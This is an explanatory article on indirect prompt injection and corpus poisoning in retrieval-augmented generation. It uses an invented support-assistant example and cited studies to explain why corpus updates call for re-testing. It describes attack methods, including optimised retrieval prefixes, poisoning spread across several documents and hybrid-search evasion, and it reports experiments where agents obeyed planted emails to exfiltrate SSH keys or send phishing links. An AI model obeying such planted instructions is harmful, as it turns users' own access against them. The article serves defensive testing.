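# Indirect prompt injection in retrieval-augmented generation: why corpus updates reopen vulnerabilities and how to schedule re-testing

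## Retrieval-augmented generation and instructions hidden in documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. The corpus is the whole set of documents the software can fetch. Organisations use RAG because a model's training ends at a certain date and rarely covers their private files, whereas they can add a new manual to the corpus in an afternoon without retraining the model.

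That openness is also a weakness, because anyone who can add text to the corpus can get instructions to the model, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A system can pass a test for it and be vulnerable a month later with the same model and code, because the result depended partly on documents that have since changed.

The following sections use an invented example. A software company has a support assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and can open refund requests. Its corpus contains 40,000 passages from three sources: a staff-written manual released monthly, customer support tickets arriving at about 1,000 a day, and partner companies' web pages crawled weekly. New tickets replace old ones, so the total stays near 40,000.

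### From document to answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software collects the documents and parses them, converting each PDF, web page or ticket to plain text. Parsing already matters for security, because a parser may keep text that a human reader would never notice, such as white text on a white background. The software then splits each document into chunks, which are passages of perhaps a few paragraphs. Smaller chunks isolate facts better and include less irrelevant text, but they can lose the context that explains those facts. For each chunk, an embedding model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. The software stores all these embeddings in a searchable structure called the index.

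When a customer types a question, the system computes an embedding of the question and compares it with those in the index. It gives each chunk a similarity score and passes the K highest-scoring chunks, the top-K, to the model. In the example K is 5, so the model receives five of the 40,000 chunks for each question. A new chunk is retrieved only if it scores higher than the fifth-best existing chunk. That chunk's score is the entry threshold, which varies by question. Some systems add a keyword search or a second model that re-orders the candidates, but the result is still a short list of passages.

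The software pastes the chunks into the prompt with the question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). The model usually writes an answer, but it can also write a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that the software carries out as an action, such as opening a refund request.

Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the whole sequence compactly. Let $D$ be the corpus, $q$ the question, $R$ the retriever and $G$ the language model. Then

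$$D_q = R(q, D), \qquad y = G(q, D_q),$$

where $D_q$ is the set of retrieved passages and $y$ is the response. Two things follow from the notation. The retrieved passages are an input to the model just as the question is, so whoever wrote them has a hand in the response. And $D_q$ depends on all of $D$: adding or removing documents can change what the model receives even when the question, the retriever and the model stay exactly as they were.

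### Why text to read can become text to obey

A language model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. In the notation of Arzanipour and colleagues, the probability of an output $y$ given an input $x$ is

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} G_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with $\theta$ standing for the model's learned parameters. In a RAG system $x$ holds the system prompt, the customer's question and the five chunks, end to end. Nothing in the formula marks one stretch of $x$ as commands and another as reference material. If a chunk contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, that sentence shifts the probabilities of the output in the same way as a sentence from the developer.

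Databases had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. A database once accepted commands and user-supplied values in a single string, so an attacker could type a command where a name belonged. Programmers now use parameterized queries, which send the command and the values separately, so the database never executes a value. Respan (2026), a vendor of testing tools, reports that the security nonprofit OWASP sees no clean equivalent for language models, because the system prompt, user message, retrieved documents and tool outputs all arrive in one stream. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made the same comparison in December 2025 and warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for database injection.

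Developers label the parts of a prompt, and the companies that make models train them to give the developer's text priority over quoted material. This helps, but it only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in a document, and an attacker who can try many phrasings may find one that works. Developers also can't simply strip commands out of the documents, because the support assistant's manual consists largely of commands, such as "restart the program", "delete the old settings file", or "contact billing if the error returns". The assistant is supposed to pass these on to the customer. They differ from an attack in who wrote them and whom they address, but once a chunk is in the prompt, its text may not show either.

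### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison popularised it for inputs that override a developer's instructions. The early cases were direct injections, in which the attacker is the person typing into the system. For example, a customer might tell a support assistant to ignore its rules and print its system prompt. The damage is usually limited to what that customer's own session can access.

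Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed that an attacker can leave instructions in content that an application will later fetch for someone else, without interacting with the system directly. They demonstrated such attacks against several models, including GPT-4 and the coding model Codex. The user is the victim, or at least a bystander, and the instructions run with the user's access, possibly long after the attacker planted them. Job applicants have since used the idea on a smaller scale, hiding instructions to screening software in white text in their résumés.

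A more serious case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. According to Kayssel's *Prompt Injection*, an introductory article on a personal security site, a crafted email in the inbox was enough to send out data from SharePoint and Teams, Microsoft's document store and chat service, without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual severity scale. Copilot's retrieval corpus included the user's mailbox, so any stranger could add a document to it by sending an email.

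The payload is the part of a planted text that states what the attacker wants done. A payload in the corpus has an effect only if retrieval selects the chunk that contains it and the model then acts on it.

### Instructions and false statements

Corpus poisoning is a broader term that means adding or altering documents to change a system's output. It covers both planted instructions and planted falsehoods, which make the system fail in different places.

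Suppose an attacker files a support ticket containing an instruction to open a refund request whenever that text is retrieved. If the support assistant opens one, the model has treated data as a command. Now suppose a partner's web page lists a fraudster's telephone number as that of the company's billing department. The assistant fetches the page and gives the number to a customer, who calls it. Here the model has answered from the documents, as its designers intended. A defence that perfectly separated instructions from data would prevent the refund request but not the call to the fraudster.

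Respan notes that OWASP's guidance also separates weaknesses in embeddings and similarity search from prompt injection, partly because attackers can exploit many of these weaknesses even when the retrieved content contains no instructions. For example, an attacker may extract one customer's passages from an index that several customers share.

Planted instructions and planted falsehoods also need different tests. A tester can check for a planted instruction by choosing a harmless action in advance and seeing whether the system performs it, which gives a yes-or-no result. For a planted falsehood, the tester has to know the right answer and judge whether the response departs from it, which is slower and easier to dispute. The following sections are mainly about instructions, though much of what determines whether a planted chunk reaches the model also applies to falsehoods.

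### Who can write to the corpus

It is tempting to picture the attacker as someone who breaks in. Often nobody has to. Arzanipour and colleagues describe knowledge bases that mix public material from sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit with private records such as a hospital's patient notes. Strangers write the public material as a matter of course. In the support assistant every source has a different set of authors:

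| Source | Refresh | Who can put text there |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monthly | Technical writers and editors; an intruder using one of their accounts |
| Support tickets | About 1,000 a day | Any customer, including one who signed up this morning |
| Partner web pages | Weekly | The partner's staff; visitors, where the page carries comments or reviews; anyone who has broken into the partner's site |

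The tickets are the easiest way in because the company invites customers to write them. At 1,000 a day, staff may not read every ticket in full, and they will be reading to solve the customer's problem, not to look for sentences aimed at a machine. If each ticket makes one chunk, a day's tickets replace 2.5% of the corpus. The partner pages are harder to attack, but they are also harder to monitor because the company controls neither the text nor when it changes. A payload could do more harm in the manual, which looks safest because employees write it and someone reviews each release. For that reason, the company is likely to trust the manual more and check it less. An outsider could add a payload using one stolen password, and a disgruntled employee could do so using their own.

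To tell these cases apart later, the company needs a provenance record for each chunk that shows where the document came from, who could edit it and how software processed it. Many pipelines lose some of this information during parsing, when they turn a web page with an author, a date and a comment section into plain text.

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can inspect the model and the embeddings, and whether they know anything about the training data or the corpus. This gives four types, ranging from an "unaware observer", who can only send queries and read the answers, to an "aware insider", who has both kinds of access. Such knowledge helps an attacker get a chunk ranked highly, but indirect injection depends first on being able to add text to the corpus, which this classification doesn't measure. A customer with no inside knowledge would rank lowest, yet could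 still add a document to the corpus through a ticket form.

The document stays in the corpus until something removes it, whereas an injection typed directly into a chat normally ends with the chat. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the OWASP guidance, points out that an injection stored in a RAG corpus can affect every later session that draws on it. One ticket may therefore reach hundreds of customers, or none for weeks and then several in a day, depending on what people ask.

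### A top-ranked risk with few recorded incidents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the best-known ranking of risks, on August 3, 2026. Prompt injection, direct and indirect together, is again in first place.

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 were based on a vote among practitioners. In the 2026 edition, the vote carried 75% of the weight and a record of real incidents carried the other 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and Invicti reports that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited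 Incidents* (2026), but the vote kept it first. The project leads chose the weights so that, in their words, "one noisy year of data" could not overturn the practitioners' judgement.

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count cannot confirm it, because it would be just as low if few attackers were trying. The count may also be low because vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products. If a planted ticket made the support assistant open a false refund request, the company, if it noticed, would probably fix the problem without reporting it to a public database.

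The ranking gives operators a reason to take the attack seriously, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often a particular system will be attacked. The incident record does not include a rate per document or per month that operators could use to schedule tests. They have to rely instead on what they can measure on their own systems, starting with who can write to the corpus and how fast it changes.

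## What must happen for a planted instruction to take effect

Suppose a customer of the software company files a ticket that contains an instruction to open a refund request. Four things must happen before that ticket costs the company money. First, the company's software must add the ticket's text to the corpus with the instruction intact. Second, the retriever must select the chunk containing the instruction for some customer's question. Third, the model must follow the instruction. Fourth, the resulting action must cause harm, which depends on what the assistant can do and whether anyone stops it in time.

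### The chance of harm as a product

Write $A$ for admission, $R$ for retrieval, $O$ for obedience and $H$ for harm. Since this kind of harm requires the other three events, the chance that one planted text causes harm through one question is

$$P(H) = P(A)\; P(R \mid A)\; P(O \mid A, R)\; P(H \mid A, R, O).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the probability of a step once the earlier steps have happened. The formula therefore holds even when the steps affect one another. They often do, because wording that helps a chunk rank highly can also make a model more or less likely to follow the instruction in it.

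The same question put to the same corpus normally returns the same chunks, so the uncertainty in retrieval comes mostly from what customers will ask. $P(R \mid A)$ is therefore the share of their questions for which the planted chunk ranks in the top five.

Multiplying the factors can conceal a serious weakness. Here are two invented assistants with the same chance of harm:

| Assistant | Admitted | Retrieved | Obeyed | Harmful | Product |
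|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, chunk rarely retrieved | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.00043 |
| Resistant model, chunk often retrieved | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.00043 |

For both assistants, the chance of harm is about 1 in 2,300. A tester who ran the whole chain 500 times, starting afresh each time, would have about an 80% chance of seeing no harm with either assistant. But the weak model obeys 60% of the planted instructions it reads, and its risk is low only because the retriever rarely returns them. If the retriever returned the planted chunk to the weak model as often as it does to the resistant one, the chance of harm would rise 600-fold, to 0.26, with no change to the model. For the resistant model, retrieving the chunk on every question would raise the chance of harm only to 0.00072.

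A tester who records only the final outcome can't tell these assistants apart, so the record has to show how far the payload got in each trial. Traffic also matters, because each question is another chance for a planted text to take effect. At a rate of 1 in 2,300, 10,000 questions would produce about four harmful outcomes on average.

### Getting into the corpus intact

Admission is close to certain for support tickets, but it can still fail. A parser may discard hidden text, or a filter may reject the document. The splitting step may also leave the instruction in one chunk and the words that made the ticket relevant in another. Long documents must be split because embedding models limit the length of their input. Contriever, a model common in research, accepts at most 512 tokens.

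The company can measure this step by filing a ticket that contains a harmless marker phrase and looking for the phrase in the index. In published experiments, researchers usually put the hostile text into the corpus themselves, which sets $P(A)$ to 1. That assumption is fair for tickets but pessimistic for the staff-written manual.

### The entry threshold

Most retrievers based on embeddings score a chunk by cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

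$$\operatorname{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score is the cosine of the angle between them. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the embedding model places the two texts in more similar directions.

Let $E$ be the embedding model, $q$ the question and $D$ the corpus without the planted chunk. The entry threshold $\tau_K(q, D)$ is the $K$-th highest value of $\operatorname{sim}(E(q), E(d))$ over all chunks $d$ in $D$. A planted chunk $p$ reaches the model when

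$$\operatorname{sim}(E(q), E(p)) > \tau_K(q, D).$$

The attacker's wording affects only the left side. The other documents set the right side, and an outsider usually can't see them.

Say a planted ticket scores 0.70 against a question about refunds for cancelled subscriptions. It reaches the top five only if fewer than five other chunks in the corpus score higher. Subjects that the manual covers thoroughly are therefore harder to attack than subjects it barely mentions. An update can also bring a planted chunk into the top five, or push one out, without anyone editing that chunk.

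### Whether planted text gets retrieved

Many early studies of indirect injection did not test whether the hostile text would be retrieved. Some used a corpus in which the hostile text was the only document, and others had the test user ask about "the latest email" when that email was the hostile one. These studies measure only what happens after retrieval.

Search researchers had studied ranking separately. Zhong and colleagues (2023) used access to the embedding model's internal parameters to optimise passages to rank highly in a retrieval corpus. PoisonedRAG, published soon afterwards, planted false statements to make a RAG system give a chosen wrong answer. One version of that attack needed no access to the embedding model because it repeated the expected question inside the planted text.

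*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, released in January 2026 and presented at USENIX Security that year) combined the two lines of work and tested the chain from retrieval to action. The attacker can't read the corpus and can add only one item to it, but can send text to the embedding model and see the resulting embeddings, as any paying customer of a commercial embedding service can.

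The retrieval experiments covered 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 documents to 8.8 million, with 100 questions from each. One hostile text was added per question, and the test was whether it ranked among the top five results. The hostile text alone never did in any collection. The experiments then added a short prefix, found by an automated search that tries many word sequences and keeps refining those that bring the text's embedding closer to the question's. With a prefix of ten tokens or fewer, retrieval was nearly perfect in seven of the collections. In harder ones, a somewhat longer prefix typically raised the retrieval rate above 80%.

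A stronger embedding model did not help. The researchers tested eight models, from small open ones to commercial services, on a collection of financial questions and reached near-perfect retrieval with all of them. Preparing a text for one question cost as little as $0.21 on OpenAI's service.

The size of the corpus made no visible difference either, and a collection with 5.4 million documents was as easy to attack as one with 36,000. The score of the fifth-best legitimate document did matter. This is the entry threshold, which Chang and colleagues call the "corpus competition level". In a medical collection where every attack succeeded, it averaged about 0.64. In MS MARCO, the collection of 8.8 million web passages, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 where it failed. This agrees with the condition above. It also means that an operator with 40,000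 chunks can't rely on their number to keep a bad chunk from being retrieved, because that chunk competes only with the handful of chunks closest to the question.

The finding that unprepared text was never retrieved may understate the risk, because the hostile text in those trials was a general demand to answer "yes" and had nothing in common with the questions. If a customer describes a real refund problem and adds an instruction at the end, the text will resemble other customers' refund questions and should score higher than a bare demand. A later experiment in the same paper, on a mailbox, suggests this too. Hostile emails that merely repeated the user's question reached the top five every time in three of four attack tasks. In the fourth, whose payload was less similar to the questions, they reached it 56% of the time with one model and 63% with the other.

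For the optimised attack to work, the attacker has to guess roughly what users will ask, but not the exact wording, since rephrasing the questions reduced retrieval by less than 10% in most collections. Guessing the embedding model matters more. Prefixes prepared on a small open model from the Qwen family worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embeddings, while those prepared on OpenAI's embeddings worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The researchers tested only embedding-based retrieval, and they acknowledge that adding a keyword search, or a second model that re-orders the results, might weaken the attack.

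### From retrieval to stolen keys

Chang and colleagues then tested whether retrieved text could take over a working system. In the simpler setting, a model answered questions from retrieved passages, and one planted document contained an instruction to reply "yes" to everything. They tested 11 open models on the 11 collections, and nearly every combination was vulnerable, often with success rates close to 100%. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than the base versions, which makes sense because the attack is itself an instruction.

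The other setting used real emails from the Enron corpus, a public archive from a failed energy company. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to generate ten frequently asked questions from the history of one mailbox. They planted one hostile email for each question and repeated every experiment five times. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, could search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run code.

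One payload was meant to make the assistant run a script that copied the user's SSH keys (files used to log in to other computers) to an outside server. When a single agent did all the work, GPT-4o ran the script in 2% to 4% of trials. When the researchers divided the work among several agents, each a model with its own role, the most effective version of the attack succeeded in 80% of trials (with a standard deviation of 7 points; the abstract gives the rate as "over 80%"). The researchers attribute this to the agent that runs code receiving the script from another agent, without the email it came from, and so having little reason to suspect it.

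GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist planted instructions much better. The retrieval results don't depend on GPT-4o, because the retriever chooses the chunks before the answering model reads anything.

The mailbox experiments also show why each factor in the product is conditional on the earlier steps. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the payload directly, with no retrieval and no prefix, it ran the hostile script 4% of the time. When the payload arrived through retrieval with an optimised prefix, the model ran the script 26% of the time. For some other tasks, the payload worked more often when given directly. A company may therefore misestimate how often an attack succeeds if it measures obedience by pasting a payload into the prompt, tests retrieval separately, and multiplies the results.

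### How often current models obey

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a public indirect prompt injection competition with British and American government institutes and several model developers (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks in that competition and later rounds. Two large developers now report results on versions of the benchmark in their system cards, the test reports they publish with new models.

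Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks were meant to cause serious harm, such as stealing data or moving money, in scenarios involving coding, tool use and operating a computer. Against Opus 5, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. The 15-attempt rate for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was 5.5%. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate at 15 attempts was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic is not a neutral party, though it did not build the attacks alone.

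In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on this benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from the same month, reported a rate of 8.5% at 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's 2.0% and OpenAI's 8.5% are not enough to conclude that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, as the figures published for Sol alone show. Sol has rates on Gray Swan's benchmark and another from OpenAI's own test, which uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported the GPT-Red rate in August.

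| Published by | Attacks | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,130 from Gray Swan | Success on one attempt | 3.1% |
| Anthropic | The same 1,130 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | 1,810 from Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| TechRepublic, from OpenAI | Generated by GPT-Red | Average success rate | 3.77% |

Some of the spread in success rates comes from differences in the number of attempts, and no simple formula converts the rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, well above the 20.0% that Anthropic measured. Sol's vulnerability probably varies by scenario, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the scenarios where it is weak and add few successes after that.

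The unit of counting can matter even more. Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 40 coding scenarios, allowing an automated attacker 200 attempts at each. With the model's extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, and these successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The failure rate was therefore 0.56% by attempt and 32.5% by scenario.

The attacks also differ. OpenAI's set includes material from a later round of the competition, which may be why Sol did worse on it. A model also scores worse if people developed the attacks by testing them on it, and Anthropic warns that its figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not comparable for that reason. The attacker's skill also has a large effect. In OpenAI's tests on an older model, GPT-5.1, the automated attacker GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

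Whether a planted instruction takes effect also depends on the safeguards around the model. In Anthropic's browser tests, an attacker had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, and 3.70% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended reasoning and no safeguards. None succeeded after Anthropic turned on software that checks incoming text for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions. The ranking of models can change with the kind of task. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded less often against Claude Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5 in the browser (0.93% versus 3.70%), but more often when the models were operating a computer (2.25% versus 0.54%).

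For the support assistant, these rates are best treated as rough evidence about $P(O \mid A, R)$, because the tests measure what a model does with hostile text it encounters. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios so that the model always saw the attack. None of the tests reproduces the company's system prompt, its five retrieved chunks or its refund tool. A system card can help the company choose a model, particularly where the same developer ran two models through the same test, but it can't provide the rate for the company's own product.

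It is also hard to say whether the published figures overstate or understate the risk for a given system. Anthropic points out that its automated attackers practise on the test scenarios and get many attempts, which real attackers usually don't. But someone who files 15 support tickets gets 15 attempts with very little effort, and each ticket can reach the model repeatedly for as long as it stays in the corpus.

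The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, commented that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures support his second claim. They can't settle the first, but no developer has reported an attack success rate of zero across all its tests.

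### What obedience can cost

An assistant that only answers questions can do limited damage on its own. A payload might make it give a false answer, refuse to answer, or show a link to a fraudulent site. The harm then depends on whether a customer believes the answer or follows the link. Some will, but others will notice something odd, and the company may hear about it.

If the assistant can take actions, a planted instruction can work without deceiving a person. The mailbox experiments included a payload that told the assistant to email a phishing link to everyone in the user's contacts. When working from retrieved emails, the single GPT-4o agent did so in 92% to 99% of trials, although it hardly ever ran the hostile script. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o tended to reject text that looked openly dangerous but readily completed routine email tasks. If so, payloads that request ordinary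 actions are harder to resist, and opening a refund request is one of the support assistant's most ordinary actions.

Anthropic considers injection especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on the user's behalf, because an attacker can use those actions to send the data out. The support assistant has part of this combination, since it can look up accounts and open refund requests. If an employee reviews each refund request, that may prevent most of the harm from a false one, whereas automatic payment would bring $P(H \mid A, R, O)$ close to 1. Limiting what the assistant is allowed to do reduces this factor whatever the corpus contains.

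Discussing an exercise in which 6,000 attempted injections had failed, Simon Willison (June 2026) agreed that developers' training appears to make attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. By that standard, a refund request that waits for approval is tolerable. A tool that sends email is harder to justify, because nobody can recall a customer's account details once they have gone to a stranger. If the company added such a tool to the support assistant, instructions planted in tickets already in the corpus could trigger it from the first day.

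## Why a corpus update can reopen a fixed vulnerability

Suppose the software company finds a ticket that contains a planted refund instruction. It deletes the ticket, adds a safeguard and repeats the attack, which now fails. That result holds for the 40,000 chunks in the index that day, the software that indexed them and the questions the testers asked. Even if the model and the safeguard stay the same, over the next month about 30,000 new tickets will arrive, the writers will release a new manual, and the crawler will visit the partner pages four times.

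The company can test its corpus in two ways. A content scan looks for hostile text that is already there. A seeded-attack test plants harmless marker instructions in a copy of the corpus to see whether the assistant would obey them. An update can make a good result on either test out of date:

| What the update does | What changed | Earlier result that no longer holds | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
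| Brings in new hostile text | The corpus contains a payload it did not contain before | A clean content scan | A scan of the new documents finds it, or false refund requests start soon after the update |
| Makes a dormant payload retrievable | The competing chunks, the customers' questions or the embedding model | Safe answers to a fixed set of questions | False refund requests start on certain subjects, and the cause is a document that is weeks or months old |
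| Weakens a step that used to stop the attack | The parser, the splitting of documents, the source labels or the removal of deleted text | A seeded-attack test that the system passed | A stored attack that used to fail now succeeds |

A dormant payload is one that is in the corpus but that the retriever doesn't return for the questions users now ask.

### New hostile text

A clean scan on Monday doesn't cover tickets added on Tuesday. Monday's seeded-attack results may still hold, because one day's tickets replace little of the corpus, but they cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

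One new document can be enough to put an injected instruction into the retrieved results. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted documents in two public collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633). Each planted document repeated a test question and added an instruction from a public set of injection payloads. The retriever combined keyword search with an older kind of embedding. A single planted document reached the top ten for every SciFact question and for 88.9% of the NFCorpus questions, although it made up less than 0.03% of either collection. With a more modern embedding model and five planted documents per question, the rates were 100% and 98.8%. The researchers did not test whether a model would follow the retrieved instructions.

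Planted documents also push legitimate ones out of the top results. With five planted documents per question, the share of SciFact questions with a relevant document in the top ten fell from 66% to 55%. A company might therefore notice worse answers on one subject before it notices an attack.

An update can also complete an attack that earlier updates began. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) divided one false claim among five documents. Each was a neutral paragraph of about 120 words, and by default only about a fifth of it supported the claim. One paragraph might treat the claim as background knowledge, while another blurred the difference between the right answer and the wrong one. A reviewer who sees only the fifth document will find little wrong with it, even if the other four are already in the corpus.

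The researchers ran this attack in 108 configurations, varying the question set, the retriever, the number of documents retrieved, the databases and the answering model. On average, retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points. Adding a second database that contained no planted documents lowered it by 8.4 points. When the attacker had poisoned both databases, the rate was about 2.6 points higher than with one poisoned database alone. The second database was a copy of the first, so these results support adding more clean text, but not necessarily more varied sources.

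Pereira and colleagues tested only false answers. An instruction may be harder to split across several passages, because the model would have to assemble the command from pieces that each look like ordinary prose. Their result still weakens the case for checking each new ticket separately.

### A dormant payload moves up

Take one question that customers ask, such as how long a refund takes. The table shows the similarity scores of the best chunks for that question before and after an update:

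| Rank | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.77 | **0.74 (hostile)** |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 (new) |
| 6 | **0.74 (hostile)** | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.70 | |

The prompt includes only the five highest-scoring chunks, so the hostile chunk was left out before the update. The update removed the chunks at 0.80 and 0.77 and added one at 0.71. The hostile chunk's text, embedding and score are unchanged, but it now ranks fourth and goes into the prompt because the entry threshold (the fifth-best score among the other chunks) fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

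A chunk's rank is one more than the number of chunks that score above it. If the hostile chunk has rank $r$, and an update removes $m$ of the chunks above it and adds $a$ new ones above it, its new rank is

$$r' = r - m + a.$$

Here $r' = 6 - 2 + 0 = 4$. The new chunk made no difference because it scored below 0.74. Deleting either of the two removed chunks alone would have been enough, since the hostile chunk would then have ranked fifth. A scan of the update would have found nothing because the update added only harmless text.

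Ordinary maintenance often removes competing chunks. Old tickets leave the corpus as new ones arrive. A manual release may drop a page, or reword it so that it scores 0.72 on this question instead of 0.80, which has the same effect as deletion. Merging pages can have a larger effect, because if the writers combine five overlapping refund pages into one, a hostile chunk that ranked ninth can now rank fifth. But a later update, such as a thorough new chapter on refunds, may push the hostile chunk out again.

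*Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents' long-term memory, reports that an attack on a system called UniversalRAG became more effective as more ordinary conversation followed the planted entry. The paper attributes this to the later conversation being about other subjects, which reduced competition from recent clean entries. That can't fully explain the effect under a plain top-K search, where adding entries never improves the rank of an existing one, so the effect presumably depends on how UniversalRAG selects from its memory. In a second system, NGMemory, which links all past sessions in a graph, the age of the planted entry made no difference and the retrieval rate stayed at or near 100%.

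A dormant payload can also become active when customers start asking new questions, even if its rank for every existing question stays the same. Suppose the company launches a mobile app and adds pages about it to the manual. Customers begin to ask about the app, and some of their questions are close to a ticket that an attacker planted before the launch. If the company wrote its test questions before the launch, none of them mentions the app, and they will all keep passing.

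The attacker doesn't need to predict the new questions exactly. Sung and colleagues also tested planted documents that contained only a few random words from each question. They analyzed 162 long questions separately, because two words may make up an entire short question. Two words were on average a fifth of a long question's distinctive words, and planting five such documents put at least one in the top ten for 39.5% of the long questions. With four words, the figure was 89.5%.

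Planted text can also be retrieved for questions it wasn't planted for. When the researchers planted documents for every NFCorpus question at once and used only the older kind of embedding, the system retrieved a document planted for the question being asked in 80.5% of cases, but retrieved at least one planted document in 96.6%. The experiment was extreme, since nearly a third of the collection was hostile, but it shows that a tester who checks only the questions an attacker seems to have targeted can miss part of the exposure.

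A new embedding model changes every score. Embeddings from two models are not comparable, so the company has to re-embed all 40,000 chunks and rebuild the index. A payload that ranked 600th for a question may rank third afterwards, or the reverse. The text that Chang and colleagues optimised for one embedding model worked with another in some cases but not in others. Safe answers recorded under the old model are therefore weak evidence about the new one, even if no document has changed.

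### The same kind of attack with other retrievers and corpora

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested how far an attack's success depends on the retriever and the documents around it. Each attack used two planted documents. The "trigger" contained the harmful text, and the "sleeper" was mostly ordinary material with some phrases that placed it close to the trigger. An automated search then replaced up to 15% of the words in each document to improve its position for a chosen question. The attacker knew that question and had access to the embedding model or a similar one.

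The main experiment used 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. With vector search, which ranks by embeddings alone, the top five contained both planted documents in 19 of the 50 attacks, or 38%. Thornton then tried hybrid search, which adds a keyword score:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat v(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,d).$$

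Here $\hat v$ is the embedding score and $\hat b$ is a score from BM25, a standard formula that rewards shared words and gives rare words more weight. The software rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 for each question, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, none of the 50 attacks got both documents into the top five. The automated search had optimised the documents' embeddings but not their keywords.

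Next came 25 attacks optimised for both kinds of score. The paper gives their success rate as 20% to 44%, but that figure does not measure the same thing as the 38%. It counts an attack only if the planted documents also stayed "stealthy", meaning that they appeared for fewer than 30% of harmless questions:

| Attack optimised for | Search | Documents in corpus | Both retrieved | Both retrieved and stealthy |
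|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Vector | 67,941 | 38% of 50 | 6% of 50 |
| Embeddings | Hybrid | 67,941 | 0% of 50 | 0% of 50 |
| Embeddings and keywords | Hybrid | 2,000 | 100% of 25 | 20% to 44% of 25 |

The adapted attacks got through hybrid search every time, counting only whether they were retrieved. The test used a sample of only 2,000 documents, so they may have had less competition. If the company added hybrid search as a fix and then reran its old attacks, they would all fail, and the company might overestimate how well the fix works.

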